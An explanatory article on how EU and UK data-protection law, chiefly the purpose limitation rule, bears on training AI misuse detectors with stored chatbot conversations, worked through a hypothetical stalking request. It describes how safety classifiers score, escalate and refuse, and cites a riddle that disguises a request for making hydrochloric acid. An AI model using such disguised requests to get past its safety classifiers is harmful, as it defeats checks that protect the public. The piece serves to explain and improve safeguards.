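# Purpose limitation and the data used to train AI misuse detectors

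## Misuse detectors, their training data and the purpose limitation rule

A misuse detector is a model that scores the prompts, outputs or accounts of an AI service for signs of prohibited use, such as fraud, stalking or help with building weapons. Companies that run AI models (providers) use these detectors, also called safety classifiers, to pick out the few conversations, among many millions, to block or send to a human reviewer. Many useful training examples are conversations that people had with a chatbot for their own reasons. Under the purpose limitation rule in EU and UK data-protection law, an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them, or for compatible ones. Providers collect conversations primarily to answer them, so training a detector on them needs its own justification.

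### From input to block or review

A detector scores how likely a piece of content is to fall into a prohibited category. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The provider sets a threshold score above which the system acts and below which the conversation continues.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for stopping questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the chatbot writes its reply, a linear probe, which is a detector that uses very little compute, calculates a score from the chatbot's internal activations. If that score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second, larger classifier and combines the two scores in a weighted average. If the combined score is also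 too high, the system refuses. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

Both stages assess the reply together with the prompt, because a reply alone can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", which is a disguised request for a way to make hydrochloric acid. The answer looks whimsical without the prompt. The detector therefore needs the exchange in context, including whatever else the user put in it.

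Refusal is only one possible result. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes adding instructions that steer the reply, stopping the reply in a narrow set of cases, and investigating patterns of violations before acting against an account. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic account of its enforcement, describes human reviewers deciding edge cases and auditing the classifiers. Users can also catch errors by appealing bans. Between July and December 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the appeals. This percentage doesn't measure how often the bans were wrong, because most of the banned users never appealed.

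### Training, testing and retraining

To build a detector, developers collect examples, have people or another model label each one as harmful or harmless, and train a model to predict the labels. They test it on examples kept out of training, set the threshold, and deploy it. Then they look for its mistakes, label those, and train again.

The fullest public description of this cycle is *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which explains how OpenAI built a detector for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In each round, the team drew a large random sample of live traffic and masked details that might identify someone. It then ran the current detector over the sample and selected some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the detector was least certain. Annotators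 labelled these items, and the team added them to the training set for the next version.

Markov and colleagues compared this targeted selection, called active learning, with random selection. They started both runs from the same 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of each, scoring 500,000 production samples per round and picking about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the samples picked by active learning contained some kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those picked at random. Active learning also improved the detector more in every category. However, a program had to process about 250 samples of user traffic for each one that a person labelled, and under data-protection law that scan is itself a use of any personal data the samples contain.

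Labels can also be wrong. Agreement between annotators and auditors is a poor measure of label quality when nearly all samples are harmless, so for each category OpenAI's auditors checked ten samples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the detector had scored above 50%. The team also split its training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to find suspicious labels in the other half. If more than 30% of the suspicious labels that were audited proved wrong, annotators relabelled all the suspicious samples.

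Retraining also draws on the provider's other safety work. A clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, commits the company to updating classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

The cycle consumes several kinds of data:

- Harmful examples, for training and for testing. Red-teamers, real offenders and text-generating models all supply them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated text, and tested several of them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data.
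- Ordinary traffic, from which the detector learns what to leave alone. Developers also need it to set the threshold. In most of their experiments Cunningham and colleagues tuned classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.
- Reviewers' labels. A label looks like a single harmless digit, but in most cases somebody had to read the conversation to produce it, and attached to an account it amounts to an accusation.
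- Account histories, for misuse that no single message reveals. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses that build on its models to store an identifier with every request and to consider giving each user one, so that they can trace violations to individuals.

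### Why detectors need data about innocent users

Very few user prompts involve serious misuse. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At such rates, a detector's usefulness depends mostly on how often it wrongly flags harmless prompts.

Suppose 10 million conversations include 100 cases of misuse. A detector that catches 99% of them finds 99. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation then has roughly a 1% chance of finding misuse. The table varies the other assumptions but keeps the 99% detection rate. Its last row uses the frequency of self-harm in OpenAI's sample.

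| Cases in 10 million conversations | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 3,960 | about 10,000 | 28% |

Catching the hundredth case would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would keep about 9,000 innocent conversations from being flagged. The provider could cut the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more misuse. To reduce false alarms without missing more misuse, the detector has to get better at distinguishing misuse from innocent conversations that resemble it, and it needs examples of those innocent conversations to do so.

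OpenAI's early mistakes show what happens when those are scarce. One version of its detector classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another tended to do the same with "all immigrants". Markov and colleagues thought this was probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Public datasets did not solve the problem, since models trained on them did badly on live traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the company's customers sent much longer prompts.

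Testing takes even more ordinary data than the table might suggest. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one innocent conversation in 100,000, a developer needs to run it on a random sample of about 300,000 innocent conversations and get no false alarms. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test either. OpenAI, for example, withheld its production test set for what Markov and colleagues call "privacy and legal reasons".

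Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% counts both correct and mistaken flags, so false alarms make up at most that share of traffic. At that rate, 10 million queries would still produce 5,000 flags. The classifier behind the figure grew out of a programme that relied on generated text, which complicates the case for training on real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the results, but they also suggest better-targeted generated data. Real traffic is more clearly needed for measurement, because Anthropic could not have known the flag rate without it.

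### The purpose limitation rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the purpose limitation rule. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics counts as compatible if it is subject to safeguards.

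The purpose limitation rule aims to respect what people expected when they handed over their data, while leaving room for new uses. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data-protection regulators before the GDPR, explained this aim in *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013). It wrote that honouring expectations preserves trust and legal certainty, but that data already gathered may be useful for purposes nobody specified at first, so the law should allow some additional use "within carefully balanced limits". A new purpose is therefore not automatically incompatible with the original one.

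The purpose limitation rule predates the internet. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), European governments had begun to worry about computerised payroll, social security and medical files, which held far more data than paper files and could be used in far more ways. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted principles for private data banks in 1973 and for public ones in 1974. A binding treaty, the *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (usually known as Convention 108), followed in January 1981. Article 5 requires that data be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes" and not used incompatibly with them. According to the explanatory report, this means that nobody should store data for undefined purposes, which counts against the common machine learning practice of keeping everything in case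 it later proves useful.

The French regulator, the CNIL, has published guidance on how precisely a provider must describe its purpose for AI training data. "Specified" means that the organisation defines the purpose at the start of the project, "explicit" that people can know and understand it, and "legitimate" that it fits the organisation's tasks. For general-purpose AI, the CNIL rejects "development and improvement of an AI system" as too vague because it gives neither the type of model nor its possible capabilities. The purpose of training a misuse detector is easier to specify, because the CNIL ties the purpose of developing a system to the purpose of using it where the system has one known operational use. A provider that can state clearly what its detector is for can therefore also state why it is training one. The CNIL still regards development and use as separate operations and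 expects the organisation to justify each. A clear purpose for the detector also does not settle whether the provider may train it on conversations collected for another purpose.

### Personal data, controllers and the related limits

All of this applies only to personal data. The modernised version of Convention 108, also from the Council of Europe, defines them as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual", and the GDPR's definition is the same in substance. Conversations easily qualify, through an account identifier or the names that users type. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition so that data would not always count as personal merely because they could identify someone. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep the existing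 definition. Negotiations with the European Parliament still had to wait for Parliament's position.

The law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A provider that runs its own consumer chatbot is a controller. When another company builds a product on the provider's model, the provider may be only that company's processor. If the provider trains its own detector on the conversations, it is acting as a controller because it has chosen a purpose for itself.

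Two other rules in Article 5 also depend on the purpose. Data minimisation limits an organisation to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, with an allowance for research and statistics. Both rules constrain developers, who want more ordinary conversations to find rare false alarms and longer histories to study misuse that develops slowly. A provider that cites safety to justify a large collection has to show that the detector needs that much data for that long.

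### Three legal gates and an example

A provider that wants to train on stored conversations must meet up to three legal requirements. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for assessing this. The provider also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6(1), such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. If the conversations contain special-category data, such as data on health, religion or sex life, the provider also needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing it.

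Complying with the purpose limitation rule and having a legal basis are separate requirements. The Article 29 Working Party stressed that a controller cannot justify an incompatible use by finding a new legal ground for it, for instance in a rewritten privacy policy. The UK has made the converse explicit in Article 5 of its version of the GDPR, which now provides that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. Unless a legal obligation or function covers the new purpose, the UK regulator, the ICO, tells organisations either to check that it is compatible with the original one or to get fresh, specific consent.

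In a hypothetical case, a chatbot user asks how to find a former partner's new address. The user gives the former partner's full name and mentions her current medical treatment. The provider's detector scores the conversation above its threshold and flags it as possible stalking. The provider wants to add the conversation to the detector's training data.

The conversation would be a valuable example however a reviewer labelled it. If the user means harm, it shows how a stalker's request can sound like an everyday question. If the user has an innocent reason, such as serving court papers, it is the kind of near miss a detector needs to raise fewer false alarms. But it contains personal data about two people. The user at least chose to type the message and could have read the provider's privacy policy. The provider would also be putting the former partner's name, whereabouts and health information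 to a new use, though she may never have used the service and probably does not know that the conversation exists.

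## When stored conversations may be reused to train a detector

Whether the provider may train its detector on the conversation about the former partner depends first on the purposes it set when it collected the conversation. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that an organisation must identify its purposes by the time of collection and state them clearly. The compatibility test applies only if the new purpose differs from the original ones. A provider that had named detector training from the start would therefore not need to pass this test, but it would still need a lawful basis.

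The purpose limitation rule protects the former partner as well as the user who typed her name. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes this explicit by extending the rule to data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise".

### How specific a purpose must be

Almost any later use would fit a purpose that a provider stated vaguely enough. In *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?*, its guidance for online services that profile users for trust and safety, the ICO tells services to be clear about why they use personal data and what they intend to do with it. A provider that gives its purpose only as "safety" does neither, because the word could cover blocking a request, closing an account, calling the police or training a model, and a user cannot tell which is meant. The ICO's own examples of a reason, complying with the UK's Online Safety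 Act and enforcing the terms of service, are narrower.

The ICO also describes a social media service that analyses likes, shares and comments to find bot accounts, and uses the same information to recommend posts. The service must explain both purposes and the lawful basis for each, even though the data are identical. By the same reasoning, a provider that uses conversations both to answer users and to train a detector has two purposes to explain.

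"Improving our services" is weaker still, because it is even less specific than "development and improvement of an AI system", which the CNIL considers too vague. For systems without one known use, the French regulator wants the developer to state the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. It accepts a description of a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker's language, age and gender, but rejects "a model to identify a person's age", because that leaves out the type of system. A provider could probably satisfy both regulators by writing that it uses conversations to train a text classifier that detects stalking, fraud and weapons requests and blocks them or sends them to reviewers.

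It is less clear whether the provider has to mention training separately from detection. Under the CNIL's rule for systems with one known use, if an organisation has a clear plan to measure crowding on trains, its purpose in photographing passengers to train the algorithm is also clear. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) are stricter in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*. They discuss customer data in sales and doubt that a reference to model training is specific enough on its own. They also treat training, validation and application as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose.

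These positions conflict less than they seem to. The CNIL asks whether a purpose is clear, while Funta and Kohlenz also ask whether the organisation collected the data for that purpose. A provider that announces only that it scans conversations for misuse has a clear purpose, but its users could fairly object that it never told them it would keep their conversations as training data.

### The five factors applied to the former-partner example

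Suppose the provider's notice said only that it collects conversations to provide its chatbot. The provider could now use a conversation to block a request, investigate an account, train its detector or train its next general-purpose model. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but it doesn't weight them and it allows others to be considered.

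The link between the old purpose and the new one separates the four uses most clearly. Blocking the request is a decision about how to answer it, so it hardly counts as a new purpose. Investigating the account helps enforce the chatbot's terms of service. Training the detector also supports the service, because without updates the detector will miss new kinds of misuse and keep blocking innocent requests. But this training mostly benefits later users, after the provider has finished dealing with the current one. Training a general-purpose model has the loosest link, since the conversation could help improve anything from poetry to programming in a product that doesn't exist yet.

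The second factor is the context of collection, including the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned. Chatbot users might expect an automatic safety check, and perhaps a human review after an alarming request, but fewer would expect the provider to keep the text for training. The former partner has no relationship with the provider on which to base any expectation. She might well want chatbots to detect stalking better, but that doesn't mean she would expect a company to copy her medical details into a dataset. A clearer privacy policy wouldn't fix this, because she has no reason to read it.

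Under Article 6(4), the provider must also consider the nature of the data, particularly whether it includes special-category data or data about criminal convictions and offences. The conversation contains health data, and a reviewer's label of "stalking" may add offence data. Both count against reuse. The provider could reduce the problem by deleting the medical details, if the detector can learn to recognise such a request without them.

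The possible consequences weigh less heavily against training than against investigation. An investigation may lead to a ban or a report to the police, while retraining a detector involves no decision about this user or the former partner. Retraining still carries the risk that annotators will read the conversation, that someone will steal the dataset, or that training data will later appear in a model's output. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that models can memorise and reproduce personal data. This risk counts more heavily against training a general model, which writes text, than against training a detector that outputs only a score. However, the guidelines exclude an organisation's use of its own personal data, so they don't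 settle whether either use is compatible.

The provider has the most control over the fifth factor, safeguards. It can replace names, limit who reads the conversations, keep the training set away from the staff who ban accounts, and delete the set on a fixed date. These measures may be enough to justify reuse in a close case, but they cannot create a link between two unrelated purposes.

The table gives the likely results on these assumptions. They are estimates, and a regulator could weigh the factors differently.

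| Use of the conversation | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the request | Compatible, or part of the original purpose | The provider is deciding how to answer |
| Investigating the account | Probably compatible | Close link to running the service, but the possible harm to the user calls for human review and an appeal |
| Training the detector | Arguable, and stronger without names and medical details | Looser link, sensitive data, and a person with no relationship to the provider |
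| Training a general model | Hardest to justify | Loosest link, open-ended uses, and a risk that the model reproduces the text |

### The UK regulator's reputation score

The ICO has published a worked example that resembles the second and third rows. In it, a service wants to give each user a reputation score that estimates how likely they are to break its terms. It calculates the score from the user's moderation history, including earlier bans, and from whether other users have blocked them. The service already holds all this information for its strike system and blocking feature, but scoring users is a new purpose.

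In the ICO's example, the service judges the score compatible with the original purpose because both purposes concern trust and safety, the consequences resemble those of existing moderation, and users are likely to expect the score. None of the information is sensitive, and the existing safeguards, including human review, appeals and regular audits, would also cover the score. The service still has to choose a lawful basis and consider updating its privacy policy, because users might not have anticipated the score from reading the policy.

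This is encouraging for a provider, since a reputation score affects users more directly than a training set does. But the service in the example had collected its records for moderation. An AI provider also collects its records of flags, bans and appeals for moderation, so it could make a similar case for training on them. Users type their conversations to get answers, though, and a detector flagging a conversation later doesn't change why it was collected. The ICO treats even running a new safety tool over stored user content as a new purpose if the service originally collected that content just to operate.

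### The Digi judgment

In the material discussed here, the Digi case is the closest the CJEU has come to this problem. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, created a test database and copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers. It did not delete the copy when it had finished its tests. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to Digi's data on about 322,000 people and sent the company a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the security flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach.

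The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that the company had stored a large amount of identifiable data for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi challenged the fine, and the Budapest High Court asked the CJEU how to apply the rules on purpose limitation and storage limitation.

On purpose limitation, the CJEU held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", like any other use after collection. Digi argued that its purpose had not changed, because the copy kept subscribers' data accessible until it had corrected the errors. The regulator argued that testing and correcting errors was a different purpose. The CJEU told the Hungarian court to compare testing and error correction with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts.

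The CJEU said the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and ensure that later use doesn't depart from customers' legitimate expectations. It found such a link here, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers were paying for. It saw nothing in the file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Hungarian court still had to check. So the purpose limitation rule did not forbid the copy if it passed the compatibility test.

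Digi fared worse on storage. The CJEU held that an organisation may not keep such a database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi said it had forgotten to delete the copy, but the CJEU held that this was irrelevant.

Correcting false alarms is the part of detector development that most resembles Digi's testing. A detector that wrongly blocks a user's question disrupts the service, and the provider may need that conversation to find out why. Measuring how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary traffic serves the same purpose. A provider could reasonably rely on the judgment for both.

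Training the detector to catch more misuse is less like what Digi did. Digi was repairing a database that its customers depended on, while a detector is used against some of the users whose conversations train it. Digi's files held subscriber records, but conversations can contain almost anything, including medical details about people who never became customers. The CJEU's reasoning leaves room for such training, but it relied partly on the data not being sensitive and on the reuse matching customers' expectations, and these conditions would often not be met.

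The storage ruling applies more directly, and it is awkward for developers because detector training, unlike Digi's testing, has no natural end. Each version makes new mistakes, and developers like to check that the next version hasn't repeated old ones. A provider could justify keeping a test set while a detector is in service, but it would have to show why it still needs each kind of data. It could limit storage by, for instance, deleting training examples when it retires the version they trained. Deliberately keeping every flagged conversation in case a future version needs it looks much like what Digi did unintentionally.

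### Whether a compatible use needs its own lawful basis

Under Recital 50, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, an organisation whose new purpose is compatible with the original one needs "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". On a literal reading, a provider that collected conversations lawfully and passes the compatibility test could train a detector on them with no further justification.

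Regulators read the recital less generously. Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them, and Article 6(1) requires a lawful basis for all processing. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the EDPB says that an organisation may often rely on its original basis for compatible research, but must first check that the basis suits the new use. A basis of public or legitimate interest is likely to suit it. Consent and legal obligations are less likely to cover the new use, because people consent to a specific use and a legal obligation has a defined scope. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in November 2026, repeats that an organisation must identify its lawful basis before it starts processing.

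The Digi judgment is consistent with this reading but does not quite prove it. The CJEU quoted Recital 50, but also held that any processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. It did not decide whether the condition that allowed the collection would automatically be enough for the reuse.

The dispute matters to most providers because of their contracts with users. A provider may process a conversation because it must do so to answer the user, as their contract requires, but it doesn't obviously need to train a detector to perform that contract. On the literal reading of Recital 50, the contract would still cover compatible training. On the regulators' reading, the provider would probably have to show a legitimate interest and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Following the regulators' reading is safer, since the EDPB's guidelines describe an organisation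 that takes these steps when it moves from a contract to research. In the UK, Article 5(3) of the UK GDPR now rules out the literal reading.

### Scientific research

A provider could skip the five factors if it qualified for the GDPR's presumption in favour of scientific research and applied the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The presumption covers private and commercial research as well as university research, so eligibility depends on whether building a misuse detector counts as research.

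The EDPB's April 2026 draft lists six signs of genuine research:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independent and qualified researchers
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way

If a project shows all six, the EDPB presumes that it is research. If some are missing, the organisation has to justify calling it research. In one of the draft's examples, an AI start-up studies bias in generative models. It wins a grant that requires established methods and public results, works with a university, passes an ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the company may profit from the results. A retailer whose marketing staff analyse customers' purchases for internal use doesn't qualify.

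Routine detector training falls between these examples, but mostly closer to the retailer. A safety team has a better claim than a marketing department to be serving public wellbeing. But the engineers who retrain a detector every few weeks usually want it to work, and they do not have to produce anything that outsiders can verify. The CNIL's criteria for private research lead to a similar result. A private organisation should in principle satisfy all of them, including novelty, creativity and uncertainty about the outcome, but adding last month's false alarms to a training set involves little novelty.

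A study of a new detection method has a much better case, especially if the provider plans it in advance, submits it to ethical review and publishes the findings. Some real projects are mixed, such as the one described in OpenAI's 2022 paper on its moderation detector. The team compared methods systematically and published the results, but it was also building a product, and it kept its production test set private. The EDPB accepts some secrecy to protect trade secrets, so keeping the test set private would not defeat the project's case.

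The research presumption doesn't cover data that an organisation collects for research and then wants to use for something else. In that case, the EDPB expects the organisation to carry out the ordinary compatibility test. A provider could therefore rely on the presumption to test a new method on conversations and publish the study, but it would still have to justify using the same conversations to train the detector it deploys. It also couldn't keep conversations indefinitely for "research" in general. The EDPB would allow longer storage for a foreseeable project or a specified area of research, and would expect the provider to use anonymised or pseudonymised data wherever these are good enough.

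The UK has a similar presumption. According to the law firm RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*, changes in force since February 2026 clarify that some commercial research can qualify. This makes it harder to exclude a safety project merely because a company profits from it, but not every engineering task counts as research.

### The UK list of compatible purposes

The UK has gone further than the EU in naming purposes that an organisation may treat as compatible. Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed Article 6(4) from the UK GDPR and moved the five factors, with small changes, into a new Article 8A. It also added a list of cases in which an organisation needn't weigh the factors. According to the law firm Magrath, section 71 came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

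The list covers new purposes the person has consented to, research with safeguards, and processing that an organisation carries out to comply with the data-protection principles. It also covers any purpose that meets a condition in Annex 2. One condition is that the processing is necessary for detecting, investigating or preventing crime.

A provider that wants to use the former-partner conversation for training could make a fair argument from the crime condition, because stalking is a crime and a better detector would help to prevent it. The wording most easily fits blocking the request or investigating the account, where the provider is dealing with a suspected offence. Training is less directly connected to that offence. The provider would have to show that it needs this kind of conversation to detect crime, which is harder if generated examples would work as well. Many detectors also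 look for things that are not crimes, such as lawful sexual content that the provider prefers not to produce, and the crime condition wouldn't cover training for those categories.

The rules are stricter if the provider originally collected the conversation on the basis of the user's consent. In that case, Article 8A doesn't let the provider rely on the five factors or the research presumption. It can still use the crime condition, but only if nobody could reasonably expect it to ask for consent again. A provider that chose consent to be careful would thus have less room to reuse conversations than one that relied on a legitimate interest.

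The government can add further conditions to Annex 2, with Parliament's approval, if it considers the processing necessary for certain public objectives. It could in principle add a condition for training safety systems. A provider that meets an existing condition avoids only the compatibility test and still needs a lawful basis. The ICO is revising its guidance on profiling to reflect the Act, so its reputation-score example may change.

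### Regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers a narrower exception. Article 59 allows developers to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme for developing and testing AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The developer must be building the system to safeguard a substantial public interest in one of five areas. The most relevant is public safety and public health, and another is the safety of transport and critical infrastructure.

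A detector for requests about biological weapons would seem to serve public safety. A stalking detector might too, but one that enforces a company's spam rules probably wouldn't. The developer must also keep the data in an isolated environment, limit access to authorised people, and delete the data on leaving the sandbox or when the retention period ends. The processing must not lead to decisions about the people in the data. The provider could therefore train on the former-partner conversation in the sandbox, but could not use that work to ban the user.

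The hardest condition to meet is that the data must be necessary for complying with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and that anonymised or synthetic data would not be an effective substitute. Not every misuse detector is a high-risk system under the Act. A provider whose detector is not high-risk has no such requirements to comply with, so on a plain reading it cannot use Article 59, however dangerous the misuse it wants to detect.

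Article 59 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a provider also needs a sandbox to join. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that the AI Act amendments negotiators agreed on in May 2026 give member states until 2 August 2027 to set one up, a year longer than before. Those amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Providers in some countries may therefore have to wait until the middle of 2027. In the meantime, they can still rely on the GDPR's ordinary compatibility test, because Article 59 does not affect other legal grounds.

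## The lawful basis for scanning and training

A provider that passes the compatibility test still needs a lawful basis both for scanning conversations and for training on them. Consent works poorly for scanning because anyone planning misuse could refuse it. The provider also can't realistically ask the former partner for consent, and she has no contract with the company. That usually leaves legitimate interest or, in a few cases, a legal obligation.

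In its final guidelines of 10 November 2026, the EDPB describes legitimate interest as neither a last resort nor an easy option. To rely on it, an organisation must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue that interest, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it. The organisation must make and document this assessment before it starts processing.

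### Which interests count

The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective" rather than hypothetical. It is also distinct from the purpose. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026) repeats the EDPB's example of a company whose interest is promoting its products and whose purpose is direct marketing. For a stalking detector, the interest might be in having a chatbot that stalkers can't easily exploit, and the purpose would be training a classifier to recognise their requests. The interest can also belong to a third party, so the provider may count the interests of people whom stalkers would otherwise find.

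Fraud prevention and information security are the closest established examples. The GDPR's recitals name both as legitimate interests when the processing is strictly necessary, and the EDPB's final guidelines discuss both as contexts in which an organisation may consider this basis. Under the 2024 draft, organisations should specify the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need for it, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*.

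Recital 49 treats information security narrowly, as protection against threats to networks and systems, such as unauthorised access and malicious code. That suits a detector that looks for attempts to hijack the provider's own systems, but a request for a woman's address doesn't threaten the network. To detect requests like that, the provider has to argue from the wider interest in a safe service. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models gives this argument a little support. It lists developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour among its examples of legitimate interests.

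A provider claiming a legitimate interest has a stronger argument if it cites the safety of its own service and the people its service could harm, rather than fighting crime in general. In its 2023 judgment on Meta's data practices, the CJEU held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or detect crime, because this is unrelated to its business.

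Secrecy can also prevent an interest from counting as legitimate. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a Lithuanian decision on "shadow blocking", in which a platform restricts a user without telling them. A Lithuanian court upheld the decision. A case digest published by the EDPB treats the interest in shadow blocking as contrary to law, so the platform's case would fail before the necessity and balancing tests. An AI provider that secretly gave flagged users worse answers could face the same objection.

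### Whether the provider needs the conversation

Under the necessity condition, a provider cannot rely on legitimate interest if it could reasonably achieve the same thing "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. Scanning meets this condition fairly easily, since a detector can't recognise a request for the former partner's address without processing the request. The harder questions are how much the provider stores afterwards and for how long.

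Instead of training on stored conversations as they are, the provider could generate examples, pay volunteers to write them, or replace the details in real conversations. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB tells developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data and, where feasible, to replace real data with synthetic data afterwards. A regulator could easily ask the same of a provider that wants to train on stored conversations.

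The words "just as effectively" do not rule out using real data. In its response to the 2024 draft, the European Banking Federation (EBF) argued that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of fraud-detection algorithms without training and testing them on personal data, and it asked the EDPB for examples involving AI. The final guidelines have sections on fraud and security but no separate section on AI training, so providers have to work out much of the reasoning themselves.

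A provider could test whether it needs real conversations by training one detector on generated conversations and another on a mix of generated and real ones, then comparing their mistakes on the same held-out traffic. If the second detector does no better, the provider has little case for training on real conversations. If it is better at distinguishing stalkers from people serving court papers, the provider has evidence of necessity, though only for the details that made the difference. The real name of a stalker's former partner is very unlikely to be one of them, because an invented name would work just as well in training. The experiment also uses personal data, so the provider would have to justify it too and should keep the sample small.

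### Weighing the interests of the user and the former partner

The EDPB made the balancing test somewhat easier for organisations in the final guidelines. According to Wery, the new version recognises commercial interests more clearly, accepts that some interests weigh more than others, and counts the benefits of the processing. It also counts safeguards that the GDPR already requires. The 2024 draft did not accept these as mitigating measures, so an organisation had to go further, for instance by letting people object without conditions. A provider that deletes medical details and restricts access can now count both measures in its favour, even though it had to take them anyway.

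The reasonable expectations of the people concerned also matter. In the draft, the EDPB distinguished customers from non-customers and warned that people may not reasonably expect a practice even if it is common in an industry. A privacy notice does not create that expectation on its own either. The draft cites the Meta judgment, in which the CJEU found that users of a social network could not reasonably expect it to process their data in detailed profiles, even to improve its product. Meta had combined data from on and off its platform, which is far more extensive than training a detector on selected conversations, but the judgment is still a bad precedent for a provider whose only explanation is product improvement.

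The user who asked for the address has some interest in better detectors, especially if the request was innocent and the chatbot wrongly refused it. The provider has to weigh that interest against the same risks and expectations as in the compatibility test.

The former partner arguably has more to gain from a detector that recognises stalkers. But training comes too late to stop the request about her, so most of the benefit goes to other people while she bears the risk of exposure. If the provider removes her name and any clues to her whereabouts and treatment, the balance probably favours training. If the provider leaves them in, training will probably fail the necessity test, which comes before the balancing test, and the health data need an Article 9 exception in any case.

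Reasonable people could differ on this judgement. Wery argues that regulators should not unduly substitute their own assessment for that of an organisation that acted reasonably, but finds the limits of that principle unclear. A provider that had written an assessment and measured the gain from using real data would have a much stronger case for such deference.

### The right to object

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, on grounds relating to their particular situation. In the 2024 draft, the EDPB said an organisation can't dismiss an objection just because the person gave little detail. It must stop the processing unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Showing that its original balancing was correct isn't enough. The grounds must be essential to the organisation or to the third party whose interest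 it is pursuing. Protecting its systems from serious harm might qualify.

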